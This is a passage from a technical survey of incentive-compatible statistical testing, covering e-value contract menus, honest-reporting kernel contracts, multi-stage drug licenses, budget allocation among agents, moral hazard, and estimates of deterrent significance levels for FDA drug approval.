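*G*(*q*) = 4.53(0.8 − *q*) + *k*(0.8 − *q*)²

with *k* = 10, which is a simpler curve than the one in the original example but works in the same way.

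| Agent's *q* | Level | Power | Reward | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 5% | 100 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.3% | 16% | 48 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 7.1% | 32% | 34 | 4.5 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 53% | 30 | 8.3 | 2.26 |

More confident agents pay more for a looser test. If an agent with *q* = 0.7 claimed to have *q* = 0.5, it would pass 28% of the time instead of 6%, but its expected profit would fall from 0.55 to 0.15. The principal has good reason to prevent this, because 44% of the agent's approvals would be null. The menu also keeps out agents that are sure their proposals are null, since they would lose at least 0.9 on any contract in it.

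### Matching a principal that sees every *q*

Shi and colleagues compare the menu with an oracle, an imaginary principal that sees each agent's *q* and gives that agent the ideal test. Under a separating menu, every agent chooses the test the oracle would have given it, so the menu and the oracle have the same error rates in any population.

If the four types in the table are equally common, the principal approves 5% of all effective proposals with the base contract alone and 32% with the menu. A principal that knew the population but could use only one test would set its significance level at 4.2%, which gives an overall false discovery rate of 25%, and would approve 23% of effective proposals. The menu therefore does better than a single test chosen with a correct prior, and the principal doesn't need a prior to design it.

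The principal doesn't need the type distribution because the ideal level for each agent depends only on that agent's *q*. Mussa and Rosen's seller needed to know how common each type was because it had to weigh the profit from one type against the rent it left to another. Shi and colleagues' principal counts only errors, but it might need the distribution if it also wanted to limit the profit it left to agents.

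The principal would also need the distribution if it cared only about the overall false discovery rate, not each agent's rate. In the example, the best levels for that goal would approve 32.4% of effective proposals instead of 32.1%, so the principal loses very little by limiting each agent's rate.

The principal has to offer the right range of contracts. An agent with *q* = 0.65 is indifferent between the contracts for 0.6 and 0.7 in the table. If it takes the looser one, 29% of its approvals are null. The principal can add more contracts in between, or raise the costs of the looser ones until agents between two listed types choose the stricter test.

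The most confident agents, those with *q* below 0.25, meet the 25% limit even if the principal approves their proposals without a test, so their ideal level is 100%. At that level null and effective proposals pass equally often, and the reward formula divides by zero. Such a contract would be worth the same to every agent, so no separating menu can include it. The principal can offer these agents a level slightly below 100%, but the closer the level is to 100%, the larger the rewards and costs have to be.

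### Is honesty almost free?

More confident agents earn more from the menu than they would from the base contract. Shi and colleagues call the average difference the screening cost. They prove that the principal can make this cost arbitrarily small by making *G* almost straight, and conclude that the principal can obtain the information essentially "for free".

In the example, the screening cost for an agent of type *q* is *k*(0.8 − *q*)². Averaged over the four types, it is 0.35 when *k* = 10 and 0.0035 when *k* = 0.1. The levels in the menu stay the same, so the principal still approves 32% of effective proposals.

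But the screening cost also equals what an agent gains by telling the truth instead of claiming to be the most doubtful type. More generally, an agent of type *q* that claims to be type *p* loses *k*(*q* − *p*)². When *k* = 0.1, an agent with *q* = 0.7 loses only 0.001 by claiming 0.6. The effort of working out which contract is best could easily outweigh that loss.

A small benefit outside the contract, such as prestige from approval, can also change the agent's choice. When *k* = 0.1, prestige worth slightly more than 0.012 is enough to make the agent with *q* = 0.7 take the contract for 0.6, and 34% of its approvals are then null. When *k* = 10, the prestige would have to be worth more than 1.2.

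The principal therefore has to pay for a margin of safety, although it may be cheap. Paying an average of 0.35 per agent, which is small next to rewards of 30 to 100, raises the share of effective proposals approved from 5% to 32%. The screening cost excludes the information rent that agents already receive under the base contract, which is about 1.36 for an agent with *q* = 0.5.

### When the market sets the reward

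A drug regulator can't choose what an approved drug earns, but Shi and colleagues suggest that it could vary the cost instead, by requiring extra trial work or a deposit. If every contract has a reward of 100, the costs for the four types in the table are about 1.3, 5.4, 14 and 29.

If *G* is differentiable and the reward is fixed, only one menu separates the types for given levels, and it can't cover every type. The contract for a more confident agent must have a steeper line, which requires a larger gap between the test's power and its level. The gap grows as a strict test becomes looser, but it shrinks once further loosening raises the chance of approval more for null proposals than for effective ones. Beyond that point, the regulator can't separate the types.

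| Mean result of effective proposals | Loosest usable level | Types the menu can separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | *q* of 0.33 or more |
| 1 | 31% | *q* of 0.43 or more |
| 2 | 16% | *q* of 0.64 or more |

A more informative trial therefore separates fewer types. If effective proposals have a mean result of 2, the ideal test for an agent with *q* = 0.5 is at the 31% level and passes 93% of effective proposals. But the loosest contract on the menu uses a test at the 16% level, which passes 84% of them.

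The screening cost can no longer be close to zero either. An agent with *q* = 0.5 expects to earn about 5.8 from the fixed-reward menu, compared with 1.36 from the base contract. The regulator may not mind, because the market pays the reward.

If the principal instead fixes the cost and varies the reward, separation fails for ordinary tests. When costs are equal, an agent compares contracts by multiplying each reward by the agent's chance of passing. The ratio of a confident agent's chance of passing to a doubtful agent's is greatest under a strict test. Confident agents would therefore be most attracted to a strict test with a large reward, which is the opposite of what the principal wants.

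### What the menu requires the principal to know

An e-value menu is safe if the principal knows how null proposals behave. A separating menu also requires the principal to know the test's power, which is how often effective proposals pass, but it doesn't require a prior over types. If the mean result for effective proposals is 0.8 instead of 1, an agent with *q* = 0.5 that takes the contract intended for it has a false discovery rate of 28%.

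Shi and colleagues find that the limit nearly holds if effective proposals are better than the principal assumed, but can be violated by a wide margin if the proposals are worse. They suggest designing the menu for the weakest plausible effect. If that effect is 0.8, the level for *q* = 0.5 falls from 18% to 11%, so the principal rejects more good proposals if the effect is actually 1.

The principal also relies on agents to judge *q* correctly, and a mistake does more damage than it would with a single strict test. Suppose an agent believes its *q* is 0.5 when it is actually 0.8. It takes the 18% test, and 57% of its approvals are null. Under the base contract, about 25% would be null whatever the agent believed.

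Finally, agents must care only about average profit. Liu and Saona give an example with the quadratic rule, scaled to pay up to 100. An analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success can report this and receive 93.75 if it succeeds or 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer.

The same can happen with the menu in the table. An agent with *q* = 0.5, a wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility prefers the contract for 0.6 to its own. In this case the agent's choice leads to a stricter test, so the principal loses power but stays within its limit on false discoveries.

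A principal that knows how risk-averse the agent is can correct for it. Liu and Saona characterise the proper rules for agents with exponential utility and a known degree of risk aversion. With a rule that works for every degree of risk aversion, the principal learns little more than which outcome the agent thinks is more likely.

### Reporting an effect when the noise is unknown

In Shi and colleagues' model, all effective proposals are equally good and the agent reports a probability. Ramdas studies an agent that knows its proposal's average effect, μ, and asks whether a menu can make the agent report μ. The trial result *X* is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The proposal is null if μ is zero or less. The principal doesn't know σ, and the agent may not know it either.

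The agent reports a mean *m* before the trial, pays a cost *C* that doesn't depend on the report, and receives *C* × *E*_m(*X*). To keep null agents out, *E*_m must be an e-value for every null mean and every σ.

Rewards based on likelihood ratios don't produce honest reports, because without a reward cap every good agent claims the largest effect it can, even if σ is known. If the agent must report σ as well, null agents can profit by understating it. When an agent with μ = 0 reports a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, its average reward divided by the cost is

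exp(*m*²(σ² − *s*²) / (2*s*⁴)).

With *m* = 1, *s* = 1 and a true σ of 2, this is about 4.5. A company with a useless drug would pay $10 million and get back $45 million on average.

Ramdas instead rewards the agent when the result falls near the reported mean and penalises it when the result falls near zero. The contract is

*E*_m(*x*) = 1 + η [exp(−(*x* − *m*)²/(2*a*)) − exp(−*x*²/(2*a*))],

where η is between 0 and 1 and *a* determines how near is near enough. Each exponential is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that is highest at its centre. On average, an agent with mean μ receives *C* multiplied by

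1 + η √(*a*/(*a* + σ²)) [exp(−(μ − *m*)²/(2(*a* + σ²))) − exp(−μ²/(2(*a* + σ²)))].

The agent's report *m* affects only the first exponential in the brackets, which is largest when *m* = μ. More noise makes the peak lower and wider but doesn't move it, so the agent should tell the truth even if it knows nothing about σ. A null agent's mean is always closer to zero than to any positive *m*, so the expression in brackets is negative and the agent expects a loss.

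The table gives average rewards in millions of dollars for a $10 million trial, with *a* = 1 and η = 0.9.

| Reported mean | μ = 2, σ = 1 | μ = 2, σ = 3 | μ = 0, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.62 | 10.38 | 8.59 |
| 2 | 14.02 | 10.52 | 5.98 |
| 3 | 12.62 | 10.38 | 4.31 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 3.75 |

When the data are noisy, an honest company with a good drug expects a profit of only $520,000, and misstating the mean by 1 costs it about $140,000. The incentive to be honest is strict but may be small, as with Shi and colleagues' nearly free menus.

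Requiring honest reports also limits what good companies can earn. This contract never pays more than 1.9 times the cost of the trial. In a $1 billion market, a company with a drug of type 2 would earn far more on average from the all-or-nothing contract on the full menu of e-values. If the principal also offered that contract, every such company would take it and report nothing useful. A principal that wants honest reports therefore has to withhold some safe contracts, contrary to the earlier advice to offer all of them.

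Ramdas reduces this conflict by adding a second reward that doesn't depend on the report. In a trial with several observations, this reward grows with the share that are positive. If there are 20 observations and all are positive, it reaches about 100,000 times the cost, before the principal weights it. Every contract on the menu includes the same second reward, so it doesn't change which report is best.

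The kernel contract also works for non-normal results if their distribution is symmetric with a single peak. With two peaks, the true mean can lie between them, where few results fall, so the agent may do better by reporting a value near one of the peaks.

If the agent knows σ as well as μ, a different contract can make it report both. The reward depends on three functions of the result that differ in their sensitivity to large values. The ratios of their averages identify μ and σ.

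### Contracts that leave no money on the table

A contract can be honest and safe but pay less than it could. Ramdas therefore also requires each contract to be admissible, meaning that no other valid e-value pays at least as much for every result and more for some. If a contract is inadmissible, the principal could pay good agents more without making the trial profitable for null ones.

The kernel contract is admissible, although every null agent expects a strict loss from it. The principal cannot pay even slightly more for results in any interval without letting some null agents expect a profit. As σ grows, a null agent's expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/σ³, while its chance of getting a result in the interval shrinks only in proportion to 1/σ, so for a sufficiently noisy proposal the expected extra payment exceeds the loss.

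Honesty and admissibility can conflict when the principal knows less about the data. Suppose the principal assumes only that results can't be negative, as with survival times, and that their distribution has a finite mean. A proposal is null if that mean is at most 1.

Consider a contract based on a single observation *x*. A null proposal might produce the same result of 1 or less every time, so the contract can't pay more than *C* for such results. Another null proposal might usually produce low results and occasionally a very high one. Any payment above *C* for high results must therefore come with payments below *C* for low ones. Ramdas shows that the admissible contracts are exactly the straight lines

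*C* [1 + λ(*x* − 1)], with λ between 0 and 1.

An agent with mean μ expects *C* [1 + λ(μ − 1)]. Every good agent wants the largest possible λ, so agents with different means all choose the same contract and the principal learns nothing about μ.

A single observation is enough if the principal gives up admissibility. It can pay

*C* (1 + *mx*) / √(2(1 + *m*²))

to an agent that reports *m*. For a $10 million trial and a true mean of 2, an honest agent expects $15.8 million, and one that claims a mean of 3 expects about $160,000 less. An agent with a mean of exactly 1 loses about $0.5 million if it claims 2 and $1.1 million if it claims 3. The principal could make each contract more generous by returning this loss to everyone who chooses it. But the agent with a mean of 2 would then expect $16.3 million from claiming 2 and $16.7 million from claiming 3, so it would exaggerate. The slack in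 these contracts is what makes exaggeration unprofitable.

With two independent observations, *X* and *Y*, contracts can be both honest and admissible. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) explains why a second observation can help, using the variance as an example. With one observation, the average payment for a report under a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of its average payments under each distribution. A result that is always 0 and a result that is always 1 both have zero variance, so "zero" must be the best report for each. It must then also be the best report for a coin toss between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/4. With two observations, (*X* − *Y*)²/2 equals the variance on average, so a quadratic score based on it makes an honest report optimal.

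Ramdas uses the product *XY*, which averages μ² because the observations are independent. The contract is

*E*_m = 1 + η [((*X* + *Y*)/2 − 1) + (*m* + 1)(*XY* − 1)] / √(1 + (*m* + 1)²),

with η below 1/√2 so that payments are never negative. Its average is

1 + η(μ − 1) [1 + (*m* + 1)(μ + 1)] / √(1 + (*m* + 1)²).

The fraction after η(μ − 1) is how far an arrow from the origin to (1, μ + 1) extends in the direction of (1, *m* + 1), so it is largest when the two directions coincide, at *m* = μ. An agent with a mean of exactly 1 breaks even under every contract. Any higher payment would therefore make the trial profitable for some null agent with that mean, so each contract is admissible. The average depends only on the mean, so the agent doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution, and the variance can be infinite.

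The step from one observation to two matters more for the theory than for drug trials, which have many patients. The incentive to report honestly is again weak. With η = 0.7 and a $10 million trial, an agent with a mean of 2 expects $32.1 million if it reports honestly. It loses only about $65,000 of that by claiming a mean of 3, and about $1.1 million by claiming an enormous one. A principal worried about careless or slightly biased reports might prefer an inadmissible contract that penalises them more heavily.

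In all of these contracts, the agent reports before the trial, and the number of observations is fixed. Ramdas leaves open what agents would report if they could also decide when to stop collecting data.

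## Repeated trials, competing agents and hidden effort (2022 to 2026)

A company that can decide whether to collect more data after seeing early results can get a useless drug past an ordinary significance test more often than the test's stated error rate. Suppose a regulator splits the $10 million trial into five stages of $2 million each, and approves a drug as soon as any one stage passes at the 1% level. A useless drug then passes about 4.9% of the time. With a $1 billion prize, that chance is worth $49 million, compared with $10 million for a single trial at the same level, which would only cover the trial's cost.

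### A license that changes after every stage

Bates and colleagues solve this problem with a license that can grow or shrink after each stage. The license *L* starts at zero. Before stage *t*, the company may withdraw an amount *P*_t, which means that it earns that much from sales under the license it already has. It may then pay *C*_t to run the stage, after choosing an e-value *f*_t. When the results *Z*_t arrive, the new license is

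*L*_t = (*L*_{t−1} − *P*_t + *C*_t) × *f*_t(*Z*_t).

If the company skips the stage, it keeps *L*_{t−1} − *P*_t.

Suppose the first stage costs $10 million and the e-value is 3, so the license is $30 million. The company earns $5 million from early sales, which leaves $25 million on the license. It then pays $10 million for a second stage, which brings the amount at stake to $35 million. If the second e-value is 4, the license rises to $140 million. If it is 0.2, the license falls to $7 million, and the company can earn only $12 million in total after spending $20 million.

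A null agent cannot expect to profit. A company's net profit is the license plus all withdrawals so far, minus everything the company has paid. A withdrawal moves money from the license to the company, and a payment for a new stage moves money from the company to the license, so neither changes net profit. Only the trial results do, by multiplying the amount at stake by an e-value, which averages at most 1 for a null agent. A null agent's expected net profit after the next stage is therefore never higher than its net profit now, which makes its net profit a supermartingale.

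The optional stopping theorem extends this from one stage to any plan for when to stop. Suppose a null agent pays $10 million per stage for at most two stages, and each stage returns either $20 million or nothing, with equal probability. The agent plans to stop as soon as it is ahead. Half the time it wins the first stage and stops with a profit of $10 million. A quarter of the time it loses the first stage, wins the second and breaks even. In the remaining quarter it loses both stages and $20 million. A profit is twice as likely as a loss, but the loss is twice as large, so the agent's average profit is zero.

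The regulator has to check the menu for every stage, because if any menu includes a function that averages more than 1 for some null type, an agent of that type can skip the other stages and profit from that stage. Bates and colleagues also extend their single-round results to multiple rounds, showing that a multi-round contract is maximin optimal exactly when no null agent can profit from it.

Good agents benefit from stopping early because they save on trial costs. In a simulation, Bates and colleagues gave one agent up to five rounds of data at a cost of 0.1 each. They compared it with an agent that pays 0.1 for a single round and one that pays 0.5 for five rounds at once. In one version, each round's result has a mean of 1.645 and a variance of 1, and the product can earn at most 1. The agent with the short trial faces a test at the 10% level, which it passes 64% of the time, for an average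 profit of 0.54. The agent with the long trial faces a test at the 50% level, which it almost always passes, but it keeps only 0.5 after costs. The agent that can stop early also earns the full 1 almost every time, and usually needs fewer than five rounds. If it stops after three, it keeps 0.7. For other effect sizes, this agent's profit was similar to that of the better single trial, or sometimes much higher.

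This license requires the regulator to set a maximum number of stages. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas remove that limit, although their agent pays only an entry cost, not a cost per round. They prove that if the reward comes at the end, a contract deters null agents exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the agent chooses to stop.

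Paying agents along the way is riskier, because the evidence may later fall and the principal can't take the money back. But a null agent's evidence has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching the level *a*. A promise to pay *r* at that level is therefore worth at most *r*/*a* to the agent, and the contract is safe if the values of all such promises add up to no more than the entry cost. If the entry cost is $10 million, the principal could pay $30 million when the evidence reaches 10, another $300 million at 100 and another $4 billion at 1,000. These promises are worth at most $3 million, $3 million and $4 million to a null agent. If total payments equalled the entry cost times the highest evidence so far, each doubling of the evidence could be worth another $5 million to a null agent, and the total could grow without limit.

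### Several hypotheses in one trial

A company can also get extra chances at approval by testing several drugs, or one drug in several groups of patients, within a single trial. Viviano and colleagues set each test's significance level at the trial's cost per hypothesis divided by the value of an approval, so the tests become stricter only if adding hypotheses lowers the cost per hypothesis.

The 2026 journal version of their paper estimates how quickly the cost per hypothesis falls as a drug trial tests more of them. It uses published data on 31,000 US trials, in which fixed costs made up 46% of the average cost of a late-stage trial, and assumes that the average trial tests three hypotheses. If such a trial costs 100, 46 is fixed and each hypothesis adds 18. A trial of one hypothesis costs 64, and a trial of two costs 82, or 41 per hypothesis. The cost per hypothesis is therefore 36% lower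 with two hypotheses than with one, so a significance level of 5% for one hypothesis becomes 3.2% for each of two.

| Hypotheses | All costs fixed (Bonferroni) | Estimated trial costs | Costs in proportion (no correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 5% |
| Very many | close to 0 | 1.4% | 5% |

Standard corrections also don't account for sample size, although a larger trial costs more and so allows a less strict significance level. When the level accounts for cost, a 2.5% level for one hypothesis becomes 1.6% for each of two hypotheses at the usual sample size, and 2.3% at twice that size.

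Viviano and colleagues repeat the exercise for trials of anti-poverty programmes, using funding proposals to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials. Doubling the number of treatments raises the cost of these projects by only about 9% to 16%, so the right significance levels are close to those given by the Bonferroni correction.

A company with several treatments may enter a trial because one is good, even though another is harmful. Suppose two drugs each face a 5% test, and a company with two useless drugs would break even. One drug is one standard error worse than the status quo and passes 0.4% of the time. The trial is worthwhile for the company only if the other drug passes at least 9.6% of the time, which requires it to be at least 0.34 standard errors better than the status quo. The regulator then expects to gain about eight times as much from the good drug as it loses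 from the bad one. Viviano and colleagues prove that the regulator never loses on average under their rule if results are normally distributed and a drug that matters twice as much to the company also matters twice as much to the regulator.

The correction also depends on how much the company gains from each additional approval. If the company needs only one approval, for example to stay solvent, and gains nothing from more, the regulator has to limit the probability of at least one false approval, called the family-wise error rate.

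A company could game a published table of significance levels by reporting one trial of two drugs as two separate trials. Each drug would then face the 5% test, even though the company had paid the fixed cost only once. Viviano and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could require companies to disclose their costs.

### Many agents and one budget

In the models so far, one agent's reward doesn't affect another's. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas study a principal that may have a fixed budget to divide among many agents, such as a drug company that funds start-ups after seeing their pilot studies. Each agent pays a known cost to enter and then produces data, and the principal divides the money by a rule it announced in advance.

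Null deterrence keeps a null agent's expected payment at or below its entry cost. The principal may also want to limit the null allocation rate, which is the average share of all payments that goes to null agents. If every payment is either 0 or 1, this rate is the false discovery rate.

Neither form of protection implies the other. Suppose 100 agents each pay $1 million to enter. If only one is null and the principal pays every agent $2 million, the null agent makes a $1 million profit but gets only 1% of the money. If 90 are null and the principal refunds every agent's $1 million, no null agent makes a profit, but null agents get 90% of the money.

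Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas define a set of possible payments, the continuous-closure, that deter null agents and keep the null allocation rate at or below a limit Δ. To deter null agents, the principal pays each agent at most its entry cost times its e-value. To limit the null allocation rate, the principal caps the share of payments going to each group of agents that might be the null ones. The cap is Δ times the average of the group's e-values, weighted by entry cost. One of these groups is the true set of null agents. Its weighted e-value averages at most 1, so its share of the payments averages at most Δ. The argument doesn't require the agents' data to be independent.

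In an example from Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas, three agents each pay 1 and have e-values of 8, 20 and 18. The budget is 40 and Δ is 10%. The principal can pay the agents only if the sum of each agent's cost times its e-value is at least the total cost divided by Δ, which is 30. The sum here is 46, so the condition is met. The paper gives three simple rules for choosing the payments.

| Rule | E-value 8 | E-value 20 | E-value 18 |
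|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone in proportion to cost times e-value | 7.0 | 17.4 | 15.7 |
| Leave out agents with weak evidence | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Pay as few agents as possible | 0 | 20 | 10 |

A principal that values some agents' projects more than others can do better by searching the whole set. With 30 agents there are more than a billion groups to check, but the search doesn't have to list them all. Its running time grows polynomially if the principal's goal is linear in the payments. In simulations with 30 agents whose projects differed considerably in value, the simple rules typically achieved less than half of the best possible value, while a search with only one condition per agent typically came within 3% of it. On average, null agents received less than 4% of the money under every method, below the 10% limit.

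Competition gives good agents a new reason to stay away. Suppose two agents each pay $1 million and share a $40 million budget in proportion to their e-values. Each collects ten observations with variance 1. The mean is 1 for the first agent, 2 for the second, and 0 for a null agent. If both use the likelihood ratio designed for a mean of 1, the first agent's typical e-value is about 150, which is strong evidence, but the second's is about 3.3 million. The first agent then receives about $1,800, far less than it paid.

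The principal can prevent this by truncating the evidence, which means capping every e-value at some limit. Truncation keeps the contract safe because it can only lower an e-value. With a limit of 100, two agents that both reach it get $20 million each. The first agent reaches the limit about 55% of the time, so it can expect at least $11 million however strong its rival's evidence is. The agent can calculate this from its own distribution and the published rules.

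Truncation prevents the principal from giving more to an agent with exceptional evidence. The principal could instead pay in proportion to the logarithm of the evidence, which would give the two agents about a quarter and three quarters of the budget in long trials. But Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas prove that under any rule without an upper limit on the evidence, a rival whose evidence grows fast enough can still take almost the whole budget. Truncation also cannot make up for a small budget. If two good agents each pay $1 million for a share of $1.5 million, at least one of them must lose money.

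In the online version, agents arrive one at a time and the principal can't postpone or reverse a payment. It gives the agent in position *t* a weight γ_t, and the weights add up to at most 1. If *W* is the total it has already paid, it pays the agent its cost *c* times its e-value when the budget allows and the e-value is at least

1/(Δγ_t) − *W*/*c*.

With Δ = 10%, a weight of 1/2 for the first agent and a cost of $1 million each, the first agent needs an e-value of 20. If its e-value is 30, it receives $30 million. A second agent with a weight of 1/4 would need an e-value of 40 if the first had received nothing, but now needs only 40 − 30 = 10. The required e-value falls as total payments rise because a mistaken payment is then a smaller share of the total. Under this rule, the highest share of total payments that null agents ever reach is at most Δ on average.

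### Agents that can work harder

All these contracts take quality as given, but agents can often improve their products, and the principal may not see how hard they try. Economists call this moral hazard. The principal wants the same agent to choose the more expensive of two actions, whereas under adverse selection, where the agent's type is hidden, it wants bad agents to stay away. The agent's choice of action depends on how much more it earns by making the effort.

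*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a client that outsources the training of a machine-learning classifier. The provider decides how much effort to put in, and the client pays according to the classifier's accuracy. When the client's budget is limited, the best contract pays a fixed sum if accuracy passes a threshold and nothing otherwise.

The link to hypothesis testing is clearest with two levels of effort. Suppose effort costs the provider 1, and the test result is normal with variance 1 and a mean of 2 with effort or 0 without. If the client pays *B* for passing, the provider makes the effort only if

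*B* × (chance of passing with effort − chance without) ≥ 1.

The client needs the smallest budget when the difference between the chances of passing with and without effort is largest. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio test gives the highest chance of passing with effort for any given chance without it. In this example, the best cut-off is 1. The provider then passes 84% of the time with effort and 16% without, so a payment of 1.46 is enough. A 5% test would require 1.70 and a 1% test 2.76, so a strict test, though good at deterring null agents, is an expensive way to motivate effort.

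The client must also know how effort changes the results, whereas a linear contract can guarantee a profit even if the client does not know every action the agent could take.

E-value menus remain safe if agents can improve their products before the trial, since the guarantee covers any agent that is still null when the trial begins. They also reward improvement. In the $1 billion market with a $10 million trial, a company with a drug of type 2 expects to earn $362 million after paying for the trial. A company with a useless drug would spend up to that amount to turn it into one of type 2.

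When agents return with new projects, the principal can also use future access to testing as an incentive. In *Incentive design in sequential statistical protocols*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Nguyen, Fallah and Jordan study a principal that sees test outcomes but never learns a project's true quality. The principal commits to a standard that depends on past outcomes, and the agent chooses how much effort to put in and which projects to submit. They show with a two-period example that such a standard can encourage both effort and selective submission. They also analyse timeouts, which restrict an agent's future access to testing.

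For example, suppose approval is worth 10, testing is free, and the test passes 5% of bad projects and 80% of good ones. Without timeouts, submitting a bad project gains 0.5 on average, so the agent submits everything. If a failure costs the agent future access worth 3, submitting a bad project loses 2.35 on average, while submitting a good one still gains 7.4. Losing access then deters bad submissions, just as the cost of a trial does elsewhere. This works only if the agent expects to have good projects in the future.

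### Agents that can improve their evidence

An agent may also put its effort into making a bad product look good, for example by p-hacking, which means trying several analyses or samples and reporting the one that looks best. This breaks the guarantees, because an e-value averages at most 1 only if the agent chooses it before seeing the data. Suppose a company with a useless drug can analyse its $10 million trial in five independent ways and needs only one of them to pass a 1% test. The company passes 4.9% of the time, so with a $1 billion prize it makes an average profit of $39 million. The regulator could base the license on the average of the five e-values, which is itself an e-value, but only if it can see all five analyses. Viviano and colleagues leave p-hacking out of their model by assuming that companies register their hypotheses and trial designs in advance, as US rules require for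 many clinical trials.

Agents can also select their evidence by looking at the data before deciding whether to enter. If a company with a useless drug could see the results for free before paying a $10 million fee, it would pay only when it knew the drug would pass the 1% test. It would then make $990 million 1% of the time, or $9.9 million on average, and would never lose anything. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas prove that if agents can work out their payment before they enter, the principal can deter null agents only by never paying them more than the entry cost. Drug trials are less exposed because the company has to pay for the data whether or not it submits them. The risk is greater when the data already exist and the only deterrent is a submission fee.

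The principal can still limit the share of payments that goes to null agents by counting every eligible agent that does not enter as having no evidence. To do this, it must know the whole pool, and the agents that enter need stronger evidence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 eligible agents enter, each at a cost of 1, and Δ is 10%. Their e-values must add up to at least 10,000 before the principal can pay any of them, compared with 100 if only those 10 had been eligible.

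Another response is to accept that p-hacking will happen and raise the critical value, the threshold a result must pass to count as significant. The economists Adam McCloskey and Pascal Michaillat choose it so that false positives stay at the intended rate even after researchers adapt to it. Suppose that after each failure there is an 80% chance that a researcher can try again. About 21% of useless treatments would then eventually pass a 5% test. Reducing that share to 5% requires testing each attempt at about the 1% level. McCloskey and Michaillat estimate a similar correction for medical research, where the robust critical value equals the ordinary one for a fifth of the intended significance level.

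In a screening contract, the size of the correction for repeated attempts depends on what another attempt costs. If every attempt requires a new $10 million trial, a company with a useless drug can't profit from trying again at the 1% level, so no correction is necessary. If the company only reanalyses the same data, the regulator has to count all the attempts as one trial and divide the 1% among them. No critical value protects against invented data, because a company that can make up any result can pass any test.

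## What the theory says about drug approval (2016 to 2026)

In the theory, the loosest significance level that deters useless drugs is the cost of a trial divided by the profit from approval. A $10 million trial for a drug that would earn $1 billion therefore calls for a level of 1%. Real costs and profits vary enormously, and researchers who have put estimates for real drugs into the theory conclude that the level could be as loose as 15% or as strict as 0.05%. Their answers differ only because they use different estimates of costs and profits.

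### The average drug

Tetenov put the level at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the last stage of testing before approval. The 2017 slides show where Tetenov got this figure:

$119.2 million / $802 million = 14.9%.

The first number is the average cost of a Phase III trial, according to a confidential industry survey. The second is the average amount that companies spent on research and development for each drug they got approved. Tetenov uses it as a proxy for average profit because a separate study of drug sales found that the two were about equal. Both amounts are present values, since a company pays for a trial over two or three years and earns revenue from the drug over more than twenty.

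With these figures, an ordinary 5% test is stricter than necessary. A company with a useless drug would expect to earn $40 million from a trial that costs $119 million. But for drugs in the top tenth by sales, which sell 5.5 times as much as the average drug, the deterrent level falls to 2.7%. If a useless drug could sell that well, a company would gain about $101 million on average by putting it through a 5% test.

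Tetenov had no data that matched costs with profits for individual drugs, so the estimate doesn't show how many drugs a 15% test would fail to deter. The calculation also assumes that a useless drug would earn as much as the average approved one. If it earned half as much, the deterrent level would be 30%.

### The best bet for a useless drug

Bates and colleagues ask whether a company could profit by testing something it knew to be a placebo. Such a company would prefer a smaller trial than average, because it would be cheaper and its result would depend more on chance. Bates and colleagues therefore assume a cost of $50 million. The published estimates they cite range from a median of $20 million to an average of $314 million.

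They apply this cost to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules:

- The standard version requires two trials, each significant at the 5% level on a two-sided test and in the drug's favour. A placebo passes each one 2.5% of the time, and both 0.0625% of the time.
- The single-trial version requires significance at the 1% level, which a placebo achieves in the right direction 0.5% of the time.
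- The accelerated version approves a drug that succeeds in either of two trials, as a placebo does 4.94% of the time.

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the last version is looser than the FDA's usual practice. They included it because the FDA had approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial with a significant result and one without. The table gives the average gain or loss from testing a placebo, and the profit at which the company would break even.

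| Version | Profit of $1 billion | Profit of $10 billion | Profit of $100 billion | Break-even profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million | $80 billion |
| Single trial | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million | $10 billion |
| Accelerated | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion | $1 billion |

For example, a 4.94% chance of $10 billion is worth $494 million. Subtracting the $50 million trial leaves $444 million.

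The same inputs explain the gap between these results and Tetenov's. At a profit of $10 billion, the deterrent level is $50 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.5%. This is a thirtieth of Tetenov's 15%, because Tetenov's trial costs 2.4 times as much and the profit here is 12.5 times as large. At a profit of $1 billion, the level is 5%. Hossain and colleagues' range for a $5 billion cancer drug is higher, at 10% to 20%, because it includes research and development costs. The cost of a $50 million trial alone would give 1%.

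To judge deterrence, it is better to assume a cheap trial, because a company that wants to gamble can choose both the drug and the trial. The assumption of $100 billion in profit is less convincing. Bates and colleagues support it with drugs whose sales exceeded that amount, but sales aren't profits, and a drug that doesn't work would have trouble selling as much. They conclude that the two-trial standard deters companies from seeking approval for ineffective drugs in typical cases but might fail in rare ones.

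### Doubtful drugs with large markets

Shi and colleagues apply their bound on the false discovery rate to the same three versions. In their model, companies are unsure whether their drugs work. Each company starts with $5 billion, and a trial costs $200 million. A useless drug earns $800 million if approved, while an effective drug earns between $1 billion and $50 billion. The table gives the highest possible share of useless drugs among approvals, first for risk-neutral companies and then for highly risk-averse ones.

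| Version | Effective drug earns $1 billion | $25 billion | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25%, 0.23% | 7.2%, 3.5% | 13.5%, 5.1% |
| Single trial | 2%, 1.9% | 39%, 23% | 56%, 31% |
| Accelerated | 20%, 19% | 89%, 78% | 94%, 84% |

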